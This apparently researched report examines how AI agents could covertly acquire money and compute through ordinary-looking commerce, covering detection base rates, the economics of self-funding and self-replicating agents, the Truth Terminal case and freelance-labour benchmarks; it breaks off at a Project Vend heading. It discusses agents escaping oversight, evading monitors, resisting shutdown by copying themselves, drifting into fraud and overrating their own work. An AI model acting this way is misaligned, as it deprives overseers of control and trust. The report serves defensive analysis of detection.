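# Disguising Resource Acquisition as Ordinary Commercial Activity of AI Agents

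## Disguised acquisition and the problem of detecting it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, accounts or money and with little human direction. Suppose one such agent offers translations and small programming jobs on an online marketplace. One customer pays forty dollars for a sound English translation of a Spanish contract, and another pays for a repaired script. The agent uses the money to rent servers from a cloud company and keeps itself running on them. The customers and the cloud company all get what they are owed, and a clerk who looked at any one of these transactions would find nothing unlawful or even odd. But the agent's operators never told it to go into business and do not know that it is selling services or renting servers.

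In disguised acquisition, an agent gains money, computing power, accounts or other means of action through what looks like ordinary commerce, without authorisation from anyone responsible for the agent. "Compute" means the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that AI systems need to run. A "principal" is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that is responsible for it.

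Theft and fraud are easier to recognise than disguised acquisition because both leave somebody worse off. A thief takes money or server time, and the owner may notice the loss. A fraudster gives the other side a worse deal than it agreed to. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026), a benchmark for fraud detection among agents that spend money, describes a seller that has the correct web domain and payment address and delivers a real service, but charges 30% above its own listed price. In disguised acquisition, the customer gets a fair deal and has no reason to complain, even though the agent had no authority to make it.

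Authorised earning can look exactly like disguised acquisition from outside. A firm may tell its agent to sell translations and spend the proceeds on servers, and every payment would match those of an agent doing the same thing covertly. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2026) describes Terminal of Truths, an agent that held a joke cryptocurrency token in its own wallet and promoted it until the holding was worth more than $1 million. The case was strange but not disguised, because people had given the agent the wallet and the story was famous.

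Some cases are borderline. If an owner authorises the selling but not the server rental, only the rental fits the definition. A criminal who runs an agent behind a false name is a principal in a sense, but takes no responsibility for the agent's actions. An outside observer would probably struggle to tell this case from an agent acting alone.

### What the disguise requires

Disguised acquisition requires four conditions to hold at once. The agent has to earn more over time than it costs to run. It has to resemble other agents closely enough that its accounts, customers and working hours do not stand out, which depends as much on what other agents are doing as on its own conduct. It has to turn money into compute, which in practice means that a company selling compute must accept it as a customer. Finally, it must have no principal who looks closely at what it does. An agent with no owner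 meets this last condition, but so does one whose owner set it up, forgot about it and never reads the invoices, or one whose employer sees healthy revenue and asks nothing further.

Since all four conditions must hold, a defender has to break only one. An agent that cannot earn money might steal compute instead, but theft doesn't look like ordinary commerce, and the owner could notice an unexplained cloud bill.

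### Where the worry comes from

The idea comes from writing on power-seeking AI. The argument is that money, compute and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a system pursuing a goal its designers did not intend would have reason to gather them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a system managing a company's supply chain, which might acquire resources and keep its options open because doing so works, without "wanting" power in any human sense.

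Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the standard long treatment, lists means a power-seeking system might use. It could get money by stealing, investing, selling products and services, or gaining influence over wealthy people, and compute by hacking, buying, renting or manufacturing. Carlsmith gives the list partly to show how hard it would be to get from seeking power to having it. The list also includes secrecy, since power-seeking is harder once humans have spotted it and are trying to stop it. Carlsmith points out that some activities, such as manufacturing, require infrastructure that is "quite noticeable". Some corrections would be easy, such as shutting down a system after the lab sees that it has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet.

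Holden Karnofsky described the scenario most like that of the translator and its servers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, he assumes hostile intent and argues only about means. He suggests that a single AI with a few human allies could make money and acquire server space, and that from outside this might look like a group of people renting servers for quantitative finance. He compares the operation to a human one because this part of the essay imagines a world in which humans run few AI systems. By late 2026 a great many agents are in use, and an agent acquiring resources could pass for one of them without posing as a group of people.

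Marino and Juels extended the argument to cryptocurrency. Much of their paper concerns outright scams, but they also single out acts that are innocent in themselves, such as plain trading, and that fund something harmful later. They write that a rogue AI's routine trading to build up funds "may not be conspicuous among other blockchain activity". They acknowledge that blockchains are public ledgers, which can undo the privacy they seem to offer, and that companies can exert control where cryptocurrency is exchanged for ordinary money or goods. They also note that some critics think the fear of misaligned AI is overblown.

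It is unclear how likely disguised acquisition is. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged the formal case for power-seeking relatively strong but the empirical evidence weak, with no convincing real-world example. It predates the unauthorised mining and spending by AI agents at Alibaba and OpenAI. Carlsmith gives a reason not to be very reassured by a lack of known cases: more capable systems should be better at predicting which attempts humans will notice, so visible attempts could become rarer even if nobody has fixed the underlying problem. On this argument, a lack of known cases is compatible with almost any level of risk, which is a reason to build better detection but not a basis for estimating how many disguised agents there are.

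### The economy it would have to blend into

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies possible agent economies by whether they were designed or arose spontaneously, and by how freely money and trouble pass between them and the human economy. The Google DeepMind group thinks the present course leads to an economy that nobody designed and that is wide open to the human one. Agents would take part in ordinary commerce at speeds and in numbers that people cannot supervise directly. This arrangement is the most favourable to disguised acquisition, because nobody has to declare what an agent is or whom it belongs to before it starts trading.

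Agent commerce is also very new. In December 2025 Visa reported "hundreds" of agent-initiated transactions, all in controlled pilots, according to Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off*. A month later, Vorniceanu's *The road to agentic commerce* (2026) still described fully autonomous agent payments as more a goal than a reality. Mastercard told investors on its third-quarter call that volumes were small but rising week on week, as The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026) reported. In an interview published on 2 December 2026 in Mynavi News' *Visaに聞く「エージェンティックコマース」の現在地* (2026), a Visa executive said that agent commerce had reached a scale that could no longer be ignored. According to the same interview, hardly anyone's assistant had made a payment six months earlier. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*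 (2026) cites a forecast that agents will complete $1.44 billion in US retail sales in 2026.

Most of this is shopping with a person closely involved. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, Digiday notes, and Visa's scheme has the shopper confirm by fingerprint or face, once when handing over the card and again at the purchase. The translator in the example is a seller, so a defender would need to compare it with a normal agent that sells, and figures on agents that shop are of little help in working out what that would look like.

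In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note from the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) point out that payment systems have historically assumed that a human gives an instruction, which fixed rules then process. They list as a risk that when an agent decides what to buy and when, the payment becomes harder to trace back to a person's decision.

### Why a large reserve is hard to hide

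One closed account, one disputed bill or one slow month could put an AI agent with no savings out of operation. A reserve of money would help it survive such setbacks, so an agent with long-term aims would presumably want a large one. Building that reserve requires more sales, customers and transfers, and probably more accounts, and somebody keeps a record of each.

If each transaction carries an independent 1 in 10,000 chance that someone notices its real purpose, the probability of staying unnoticed through *n* transactions is 0.9999 to the power *n*. That is about 90% after 1,000 transactions, 37% after 10,000 and less than 1% after 50,000. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, but any fixed risk per transaction produces the same kind of decline.

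The risk of detection can change over time. A long record of satisfied customers may lower suspicion, and a large turnover is unremarkable among businesses of the same size. An agent can also spread its wealth across many small accounts, but the connections among those accounts are evidence too. *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (2026) makes this point about money laundering, where no individual transaction is anomalous and only the relationship among transactions, accounts or time windows reveals the scheme. If the agent also copied itself, as in the scenario of *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), each copy would add a hosting bill.

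Defenders can also take a reserve away. Issuers of the major stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, can freeze funds selectively, as Marino and Juels note, and banks can freeze accounts. On a larger scale, Karnofsky argues that if AI systems made it obvious that they were working against humanity, people could shut down the few places that house most of the servers. Carlsmith thinks that a system with long-term aims might behave well for a long time after release, because open power-seeking would not yet be worth the risk of detection. This helps defenders more in the short term than in the long term. Small sums do the least harm but are the hardest to find, and a system that waits with a small sum may look ordinary for years.

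### Base rates and false positives

Suppose a platform hosts 1,000,000 agent accounts, of which 100 are disguised. The base rate, meaning the share of all accounts that are disguised, is 1 in 10,000. The platform has a detector that catches 95% of disguised accounts and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones.

Run over the whole platform, it flags 95 of the 100 disguised accounts. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 innocent accounts, which makes 9,999 false positives. Out of 10,094 flags, 95 are right, or 0.94%. More than 99 in every 100 flagged accounts belong to somebody doing honest business. In general, with base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of flags that are right is

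*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

and when *b* is tiny, *f* decides nearly everything. A detector that caught all 100 disguised accounts would raise the share only to 0.99%. One that still caught 95 but wrongly flagged 1 innocent account in 10,000 would raise it to 49%.

This problem is familiar in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued that a detection system's performance is limited by its false alarms rather than by its ability to spot intrusions. Beznosov's lecture slides, *Intrusion Detection* (2012), reprint the central calculation from a later version of the paper. A computer system produces a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, it must raise false alarms on no more than about 1 record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to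 be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are genuine, and Axelsson remarks that by then nobody will care when the alarm goes off.

Two decades did not help much. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the best false-alarm rates had improved by roughly a factor of ten since Axelsson while the volume of data had grown by more than that. Erbacher worked out that a typical published rate, applied to one organisation's incoming traffic, would require over 147,000 analysts. That number depends on counting every packet of data separately, and Erbacher concedes that counting whole sessions is less of a problem. The same goes for agents, where judging accounts gives far fewer cases to clear than judging payments. Srivastava and Paul put one human review at 143 times the value of the median agent payment in their data, which was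 $0.007. So a review costs about a dollar. It would be absurd to spend that on every flagged payment, but at the same price all 10,094 flagged accounts would cost some $10,000 to go through, and a payment company could pay that. (Finding out who really stands behind an account would surely cost more than a dollar.)

People disagree about how to handle false positives. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) covers a technically similar problem, in which attackers use the legitimate tools already on a computer. Its detector produced far more false positives than expected. The paper recommends accepting them and employing analysts to sort through the alerts, because tuning the detector to reduce them risks missing real attacks. Axelsson worried that analysts would stop believing the alarms. For agent accounts, the right approach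 probably depends on what happens after an account is flagged. A flagged account is about 94 times more likely to be disguised than one picked at random, which is a good reason to look closer. But a flag would be terrible grounds for freezing an account, because freezing every flagged account would shut out 9,999 honest businesses to catch 95 disguised ones.

### Independent checks and moving baselines

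The closer look can be a second check, applied only to the 10,094 flagged accounts. If it has the same rates as the first, 95% and 1%, it confirms about 90 of the 95 disguised accounts and wrongly confirms about 100 of the 9,999 innocent ones. Then 47% of the remaining flags are right, and a human team could review those 190 or so accounts in a few weeks.

All of that improvement depends on the second check making its mistakes independently of the first. Many of the 9,999 will be honest but unusual, such as a new firm whose agent works through the night and spends most of its income on servers. If the second check also reacts to odd hours and heavy server bills, it will flag the same firm again. The table shows what happens as the overlap in mistakes grows, assuming the second check still confirms 90 disguised accounts.

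| Innocent accounts from the first check that the second also flags | False flags left | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 100 | 47% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| All of them | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Two detectors trained on the same payment records are likely to sit well down this table. They can also miss the same accounts. An agent that has come to resemble its neighbours is hard to pick out for any detector that judges by resemblance, so the second check is likely to miss the same five accounts as the first. The 95% figure is only as reliable as the examples it was measured on. In the simulations of *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (2026), detection rates ranged from 100% for agents overstepping their permissions down to 72% for compromised agents, and the paper warns that these results are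 not evidence about real payment systems.

It is easier to get an independent check from a different kind of evidence than from a second look at the same kind. Srivastava and Paul distinguish five levels at which an agent's payment can be observed: the agent's own reasoning, the payment request, the settlement, the other party to the deal, and the principal. Each level reveals only some kinds of wrongdoing, and no single party sees all five. The principal looks like the most promising level for detecting disguised acquisition, because a payment can be normal even when nobody is accountable for it. Several identity schemes now try to make that accountability checkable. The drawback is that platforms, payment companies and cloud providers would have to share what they know, and each has customers and competitors to consider.

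Adding more automated monitors does not solve the detection problem either. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a report in which the Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, expects AI systems to take over much of the monitoring of other agents because human oversight will not scale. That may well be unavoidable, but monitors built on similar models could share blind spots, in which case a second monitor would improve detection much less than it appears to.

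The example so far assumes a baseline, which is a measured picture of normal activity, and the 1% false-positive rate means nothing without one. Suppose honest agents change their habits, as they did during 2026, and the old detector now flags 3% of them. False positives rise to 29,997 and the share of correct flags drops to 0.3%. Continually relearning the baseline from recent traffic would help, but Beznosov warns that an attacker may teach an anomaly detector that illegitimate activity is ordinary, and Srivastava and Paul warn that a patient counterparty can shift the baseline. There is also little data to learn from. The settlements in Srivastava and Paul's data came from six agents, one of which made 81.6% of the payments.

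The base rate is also unknown, and the figure of 100 disguised accounts was made up. If 10 of the million accounts were disguised, about 0.1% of the detector's flags would be correct, compared with 49% if 10,000 were. Nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth, and an operator with 10,000 flags could not tell from that number whether they included ten disguised agents or a hundred.

Disguised agents may not sound or behave differently from other agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) found agents openly discussing the need to build up capital in wallets outside human control, often as a matter of survival. In the experiments of *AI Agent Economics* (2026), agents that needed energy to keep operating produced, traded and acquired resources though nobody had given them economic instructions. A detector that looked for talk of independence,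 or for resource gathering alone, would therefore produce far too many false positives. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes agents with their own wallets and with identities independent of any human operator. If many people built such agents openly, even an account that nobody answers for could stop being a warning sign.

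## A model of an AI agent that pays its own costs

*Self-Sovereign Agent*, a 2026 paper by Wenjie Qu, Xuandong Zhao, Jiaheng Zhang and Dawn Song, describes what an AI agent that no one is responsible for would need in order to pay its own costs and keep running without human involvement.

The paper is more about independence than concealment. Its agents pursue goals set by a developer, who may have launched them openly, for profit or as an experiment. But an agent acting against its operators' wishes would face the same costs, so most of the economic analysis would also apply to it.

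### Four properties and four levels

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties. Operational independence means the agent can carry out tasks, including running programs and using online services, without real-time human oversight. Resource autonomy means it can obtain, manage and spend enough money or computing credit to keep running without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means it can move or copy itself between computer systems, so that no single party can easily shut it down. Adaptive capability means it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

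An agent could have some of these properties and lack others, so the paper arranges them in four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks on a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the process or withdraws the passwords |
| 2. Self-funded | Hold and spend its own money, and earn enough to cover its costs | The host shuts down the machine or closes the account |
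| 3. Replicating | Start copies of itself on other machines | Hosts shut copies down faster than new ones start |
| 4. Adaptive | Rewrite its own strategies, tools and code as platforms respond | No single organisation can do it alone |

The translator that rents its own servers would be at Level 2. It pays its own costs, but it runs on one company's machines under one account. The paper calls this dependence a "choke point". The host can switch the agent off however much money it has. A company whose service the agent needs can do the same by demanding proof of identity, if the agent has only one account there.

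This helps a defender only if the host knows there is something to switch off. An agent that stays disguised has little need for Level 3, because nobody is trying to shut it down. Copying itself would protect the agent after discovery, but would also make discovery more likely.

Qu and colleagues argue that the parts for all four levels already exist and that somebody could combine them. They concede there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions. Small early mistakes build up over a long job, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions or memory may get worse at tasks it used to do well.

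### Objections about motive, control and law

Developers may have little reason to build an agent they cannot control. Qu and colleagues reply that dependence on platforms is a business risk too, because one suspended account can end the income, and that some people will release independent agents just to see what happens. The second reason is more convincing than the first, because a developer who wants a profit also wants to collect it. Qu and colleagues themselves expect early versions to share a wallet with the developer or pay the developer part of their surplus as a kind of tax.

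*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes current practice similarly. An agent trades or sells analysis, receives payment into its own wallet and spends the money on whatever keeps it running, which the paper calls a "digital metabolism". But the principal holds the owner keys, sets the objective and takes the surplus. This helps defenders, because they can follow the surplus to the person who collects it.

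Another objection is that cloud companies, platforms or governments could keep such agents out. *Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that an agent can spread across providers and countries, so central control affects how common these agents are but cannot rule them out. This is a large concession, because most defenders would be satisfied with making them rare.

The paper argues separately that rare agents could still matter, citing early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which looked marginal but had lasting effects. The comparison is a poor fit for an agent that supports itself through ordinary commerce, because such an agent must pay for its own computing, while a botnet can grow almost for free on machines that other people pay for.

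Qu and colleagues argue that legal liability can deter people from launching these agents only if a court can find the owner and the owner still controls the agent. Someone who has lost interest, or who launched the agent anonymously, may not care. They suggest attaching legal obligations to the agent's money, which authorities could freeze or seize, while still holding liable the people who enable or profit from a launch.

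The paper concedes more to the objection that agents cannot earn enough than to any other. It accepts the objection for the near term and says that it helps explain why no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet.

### The break-even condition

An agent reaches Level 2 when the revenue it can expect over some period, such as a week, is at least as large as its costs over the same period:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + failed attempts

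Inference is the computation a model performs each time it produces an answer. Tools are outside services that the agent pays to use, cloud means rented servers and storage, and transaction fees are mostly charges for moving cryptocurrency. Failed attempts are a separate term because the agent pays for the computation even when the customer rejects the result.

The paper cites a developer who reported that an AI agent had written and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week through a platform's payments to authors. It also cites MiniMax, an AI company, which reported that its M2.5 model costs about $1 an hour to run. Running an agent at that rate for all 168 hours of a week would cost about $168, leaving roughly $32 of the $200.

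Both figures are uncertain. The $200 comes from a LinkedIn post about a single week, and the $1 comes from a vendor that sells the model and chose the settings. They also describe different systems, and the paper gives no running costs for the blog agent. If that agent needed only 40 hours to write its posts, it would have spent $40 at MiniMax's rate and kept $160. But the $1 appears to cover only the model. If so, servers, paid tools and fees would have to come out of the $32.

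The surplus is also fragile because it depends on the price per post, which was about ten cents. A 16% fall in that price would eliminate the surplus, and a 20% fall would reduce the week's revenue to $160 and leave the agent with an $8 loss. A platform could cause such a fall by changing what it pays authors.

Even if the averages hold, a single week without income costs the agent $168, which is more than five weeks' surplus. The post *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, from a blog presented as an AI agent's own, is even weaker evidence. It reports that the agent spent $2,370 and earned $50 in 79 days, and that all five of its sources of income failed within the first 40.

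Copying also depends on the surplus. Qu and colleagues say that a family of copies lasts when new copies start faster than existing ones are taken down. If a copy needs its first week's running costs in advance, an agent saving $32 a week needs just over five weeks to afford one. If hosts closed such accounts after four weeks on average, they would remove copies faster than the agents could pay for new ones. An agent with no surplus could not pay for a copy at all.

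### Failed attempts

An earlier draft of *Self-Sovereign Agent* gives the example of an agent that earns $5 from work such as designing a poster and pays 75 cents in running costs. The numbers are made up, but they help show how much depends on the last term of the condition. If each attempt costs 75 cents and a customer pays $5 for a good poster, the agent breaks even when 15% of its attempts succeed. At 2.5%, the success rate the paper quotes from a 2025 test on freelance projects, the agent would spend $30 on attempts for each sale.

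*On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an agent's costs grow faster than the length of the task, while a human's grow in proportion to it, and that this creates a "reliability wall" that cheaper inference cannot remove.

Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of getting through each hour of a job without a fatal mistake, discovers any such mistake only at the end, and then has to start again. A ten-hour job takes about 17 hours of computing on average, a 40-hour job about 310, and a 100-hour job nearly 17,000. If computing costs $1 an hour and a human charges $20 an hour, the agent is cheaper for jobs of up to about 58 hours. Halving the price of computing would raise that limit only to about 72 hours. Raising the agent's chance of getting through each hour to 99% would help far more, extending the limit to nearly 300 hours at the original price.

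These numbers are also invented, and an agent that checks its work as it goes would do much better. But they suggest that an agent with little money would stick to short jobs, which it can finish in one or two attempts and which every other agent can also do.

### Competition from authorised agents

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 forum post about agents that spread by copying a few small text files, predicts that agents will be economically competitive at whatever they can do, because they can work for much less than a human. That is probably right about competition with humans, but a self-funding agent also has to compete with agents that have owners.

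The clearest statement of this objection is in the comments on *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, another forum post from 2026. The post imagines an open-source agent that can cover its own computing costs and make a modest profit. It predicts that people will launch huge numbers of such agents once the returns are good enough, and gives about a 35% chance that something vaguely like this happens in the next few years. A commenter replies that the value of labour is relative. Even if the open-source model is the best on the market, its independent copies compete with copies that companies own. The companies buy computing, storage and electricity more cheaply in bulk, and they already have customers. According to the commenter, any such firm can start a new worker for less than it costs the lone agent to keep running.

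In the blog example, suppose a company pays half as much for the same computing, so it spends $84 a week while the independent agent spends $168. The company could sell the same posts for $100 a week and make $16, but the independent agent would lose $68 a week at that price. Other companies with similar costs would then push the price towards $84.

Online gig work could therefore become subsistence labour for agents, paying just enough to keep the cheapest ones running. An independent agent with average costs would have to leave the market. One that somehow matched the companies' costs would survive but could not build up a reserve.

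*Personality Self-Replicators* mentions experiments in which agents tried to fund themselves through prediction markets, gig work, new cryptocurrency tokens and job applications. Many failed and some succeeded, but the author says it is very difficult to separate the successes from hype, since one way to make money from these agents is to sell people a guide to making money from them. A commenter points out that the best models are expensive to run and doubts that there is much room for agents to cover that cost, even through scams.

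### Narrow niches and falling costs

Qu and colleagues reply that an agent needs to be profitable only in a few narrow fields, or only during some periods. This seems right, though limited. Companies with cheap computing will not take every small job, especially when computing is scarce and they have better uses for it. As long as they leave some customers unserved, the price those customers pay can stay high enough to cover a less efficient seller's costs. For example, an agent that repairs files for an obsolete accounting program might keep a decent margin for years.

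A niche like that is small, however, and copies of the agent would soon compete with one another for the same customers. Having few rivals helps the agent's margin but also makes it harder to hide. Thousands of agents may offer cheap translations, and one more would be hard to pick out. If only four sellers repair those accounting files, a customer or platform could investigate all of them in an afternoon.

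Falling costs will not improve the independent agent's position against the companies, because costs are falling for everyone. If every agent's running costs halve, competition will pass most of the saving on to customers. The independent agent will gain an advantage over human freelancers, and perhaps some profit while prices catch up. Cheaper computing does make concealment easier, because an agent that needs $20 a week to keep running leaves a smaller trail than one that needs $168. How much an agent has to pay depends partly on the price of rented chips.

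The competition argument is weaker against an agent that never leaves its operator's servers. Such an agent pays nothing for inference, so it can undercut any competitor and still profit. This works only as long as the operator doesn't check the computing bill or doesn't ask what the work was for.

The objection makes a large population of prosperous disguised agents look unlikely as long as ordinary firms can run the same models. It is a much weaker argument against the existence of a few that make little money.

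### Crime as a better-paid alternative

An agent that cannot cover its costs through honest work might turn to crime, which sometimes pays much better. METR (2024), a group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, at first thought that rogue agents might struggle to earn enough to acquire more hardware, but later concluded that revenue was not a decisive barrier. It gave the example of business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier and ask for a payment. A 5% share of that market would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

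Fraud is a fair answer to the claim that agents cannot fund themselves, but it would not pass as ordinary business for long, because a defrauded company will probably call its bank and the police. Even if an agent committed only one fraud and then ran on the proceeds, it would be spending money that investigators were trying to trace.

The commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* expects the lone agent to be outcompeted in crime as well, because cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would use the same models with some of the advantages that companies have. Another commenter thinks stolen computing could outweigh those advantages, because a program that runs on hijacked machines has no hosting bill. Like other crime, though, stealing computing would give up the disguise of an ordinary business.

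An agent can drift into crime without anyone planning it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* warns that an agent told to maximise revenue may find over time that spam or phishing earns more than its earlier work. Training an agent to respect the law reduces this risk, though the authors do not expect it to be a complete safeguard. The same incentive complicates the case for banning self-funding agents, because a ban that closed lawful work to all of them would leave crime as the main source of income for any that remained. This is one reason to consider identifying them instead.

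### Truth Terminal

The chatbot Truth Terminal, which Marino and Juels call Terminal of Truths, has a reputation for having made its own fortune. *Self-Sovereign Agent* counts it among the partly self-sovereign agents that developers have already built and describes it as managing its own cryptocurrency wallet, but the chatbot's creator has described a different arrangement.

Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand, released the bot on X in spring 2024 to post jokes and musings. According to Helm, a journalist writing for The Information, it had only a few dozen followers until the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began chatting with it that summer. Andreessen then sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. The two had discussed the grant in public posts, as International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reported, and the money was meant to help with the bot's projects, including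 the launch of a token.

The larger sum came in October. Truth Terminal had been promoting a mock religion based on a crude internet joke. According to *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), an anonymous developer created a cryptocurrency token called GOAT in its honour. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (Lazar, 2024) recounts that a user on X invited the bot to post a wallet address so that people could send it some GOAT. The bot did, and it ended up with about 1.93 million GOAT, worth just over $1 million when the price reached 52 cents.

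Some versions of the story went much further. According to a widely shared post that the Daily Dot quoted, the AI created a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. That was the value of all of the roughly one billion GOAT tokens in existence, and the bot's wallet held about 0.2% of them.

Truth Terminal got this money from gifts, one of which had risen in price, rather than by selling work. At $1 an hour, Andreessen's $50,000 alone would keep an agent running for nearly six years. The blog-writing agent, saving $32 a week, would need 30 years to accumulate that much.

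Ayrey controlled the wallet. According to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, he said so in October 2024 and added that he planned to transfer it to a legal entity. In ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*, he describes that entity as a trust or something similar and promises not to touch the holdings until there is a transparent way of governing them. Lazar notes that people kept trying to trick the bot into sending them money, which was pointless because it could act only through Ayrey. He also explains that law and morality currently treat an AI agent as software operated by the person who deploys it. On that view, Ayrey was responsible for the fortune, even though headlines called the AI a millionaire.

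ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* reported that a foundation had taken over managing the wallet by late January 2025. Ayrey and a finance committee accepted a private offer for part of the bot's holding in another joke token, on condition that the buyer not sell in a way that moved the market. Ayrey said the foundation could afford to hire staff, give grants and buy chips. The money could therefore be turned into compute, but people with known roles would make the purchases.

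The bot also had some independence. Ayrey said that it wrote all its own posts, although he filtered out racist ones and chose which messages it answered. In the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he said that he picked among the branches of text the model produced, and that it had persuaded him through its humour to act on its behalf. A person who acts for an AI system because he likes it is still a principal whom others can question, and Ayrey answered questions in public throughout.

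The value of Truth Terminal's holding depended on traders believing that it was an AI. On 20 October it misspelled "groups" in a post, and traders began to suspect that a human was writing its messages. Their suspicion drove GOAT down by nearly 60%, to 21 cents, and cut the bot's holding to about $400,000. The price recovered within days.

Other agents have since tried to fund themselves with tokens. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets, issue tokens to pay for their upkeep, and breed successors, some of which have died out under market pressure. Qu and colleagues think most such systems are fragile because they rely on a single source of income, usually memecoins, and a platform can cut off that income by changing its rules. These tokens also sell only if buyers hear about them. An agent that sells translations can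 do without that attention, but it has to keep finding paying customers.

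## Tests of whether AI agents can earn money by ordinary work

To pay its own costs, an AI agent has to do work that customers will accept, sell it for more than it costs to do, and keep the business going without help when something breaks. Most tests cover only one or two of these abilities. In one benchmark, agents do real freelance projects, but they aren't paid and never deal with a client. In several shops and a café, agents handle real customers and money, but people stock the shelves and make the coffee.

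### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a test made up of 240 real projects, most of which came from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some much larger projects raised the means to 28.9 hours and about $633.

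Each agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate".

The best agent scored 2.5% on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* when the test came out in October 2025. By July 2026 the top score was 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Fable 5 leads the RLI ranking, but the best current rate is probably higher than 15.8% because Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which Hinchcliffe (2026) discusses alongside the index in *The Looming Labor Cliff*.

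Both better models and changes to the test setup contributed to the increase. The spending limit for each project rose from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and each agent could work for up to 24 hours. A second agent criticised the work and sent it back for revision. An agent covering its own costs would have to pay for the extra computing.

If an agent spends its full spending limit on every project, its cost per project accepted by a client, including failed attempts, is the limit divided by the success rate.

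| Model | Projects completed | Spending limit per project | Cost per accepted project at the full limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $949 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50 | $600 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $50 | $800 |

At the average price of $633, Opus 4.8 would make $33 on each accepted project and the other two models would lose money. Real spending was lower than this calculation assumes, because the Center for AI Safety set the limits high enough that most projects would finish below them. Fable 5 could break even at the average price if it spent $100 per attempt, but at the median price of $200 it would have to spend no more than about $32 per attempt. Humans charged these prices, and competition among agents would probably push them down.

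An agent could improve these odds by choosing jobs that suit it. At the launch, Scale AI found successes mostly in audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. But the Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. An automated judge that the center built also overrated the work, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects when human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed.

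An agent that can't tell good work from bad will send out a lot of bad work. Customers will complain and want refunds, which threatens the agent's disguise as well as its profit.

Success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as the time a person needed for the work rose, which counts against the "reliability wall" of *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*. Agents finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but they could not do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. An agent might therefore be able to take some large, well-paid jobs, provided it could tell which ones it could complete.

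The benchmark also omits much of a freelancer's job. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes projects that require talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that its tasks are so self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could automate whole professions. A freelancer also has to find clients, agree on a price, answer questions and get paid. Reputation matters too, and a new seller has no job history, while the freelancers Mazeika and colleagues recruited had verified accounts and an average of 89 earlier jobs.

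### Project Vend

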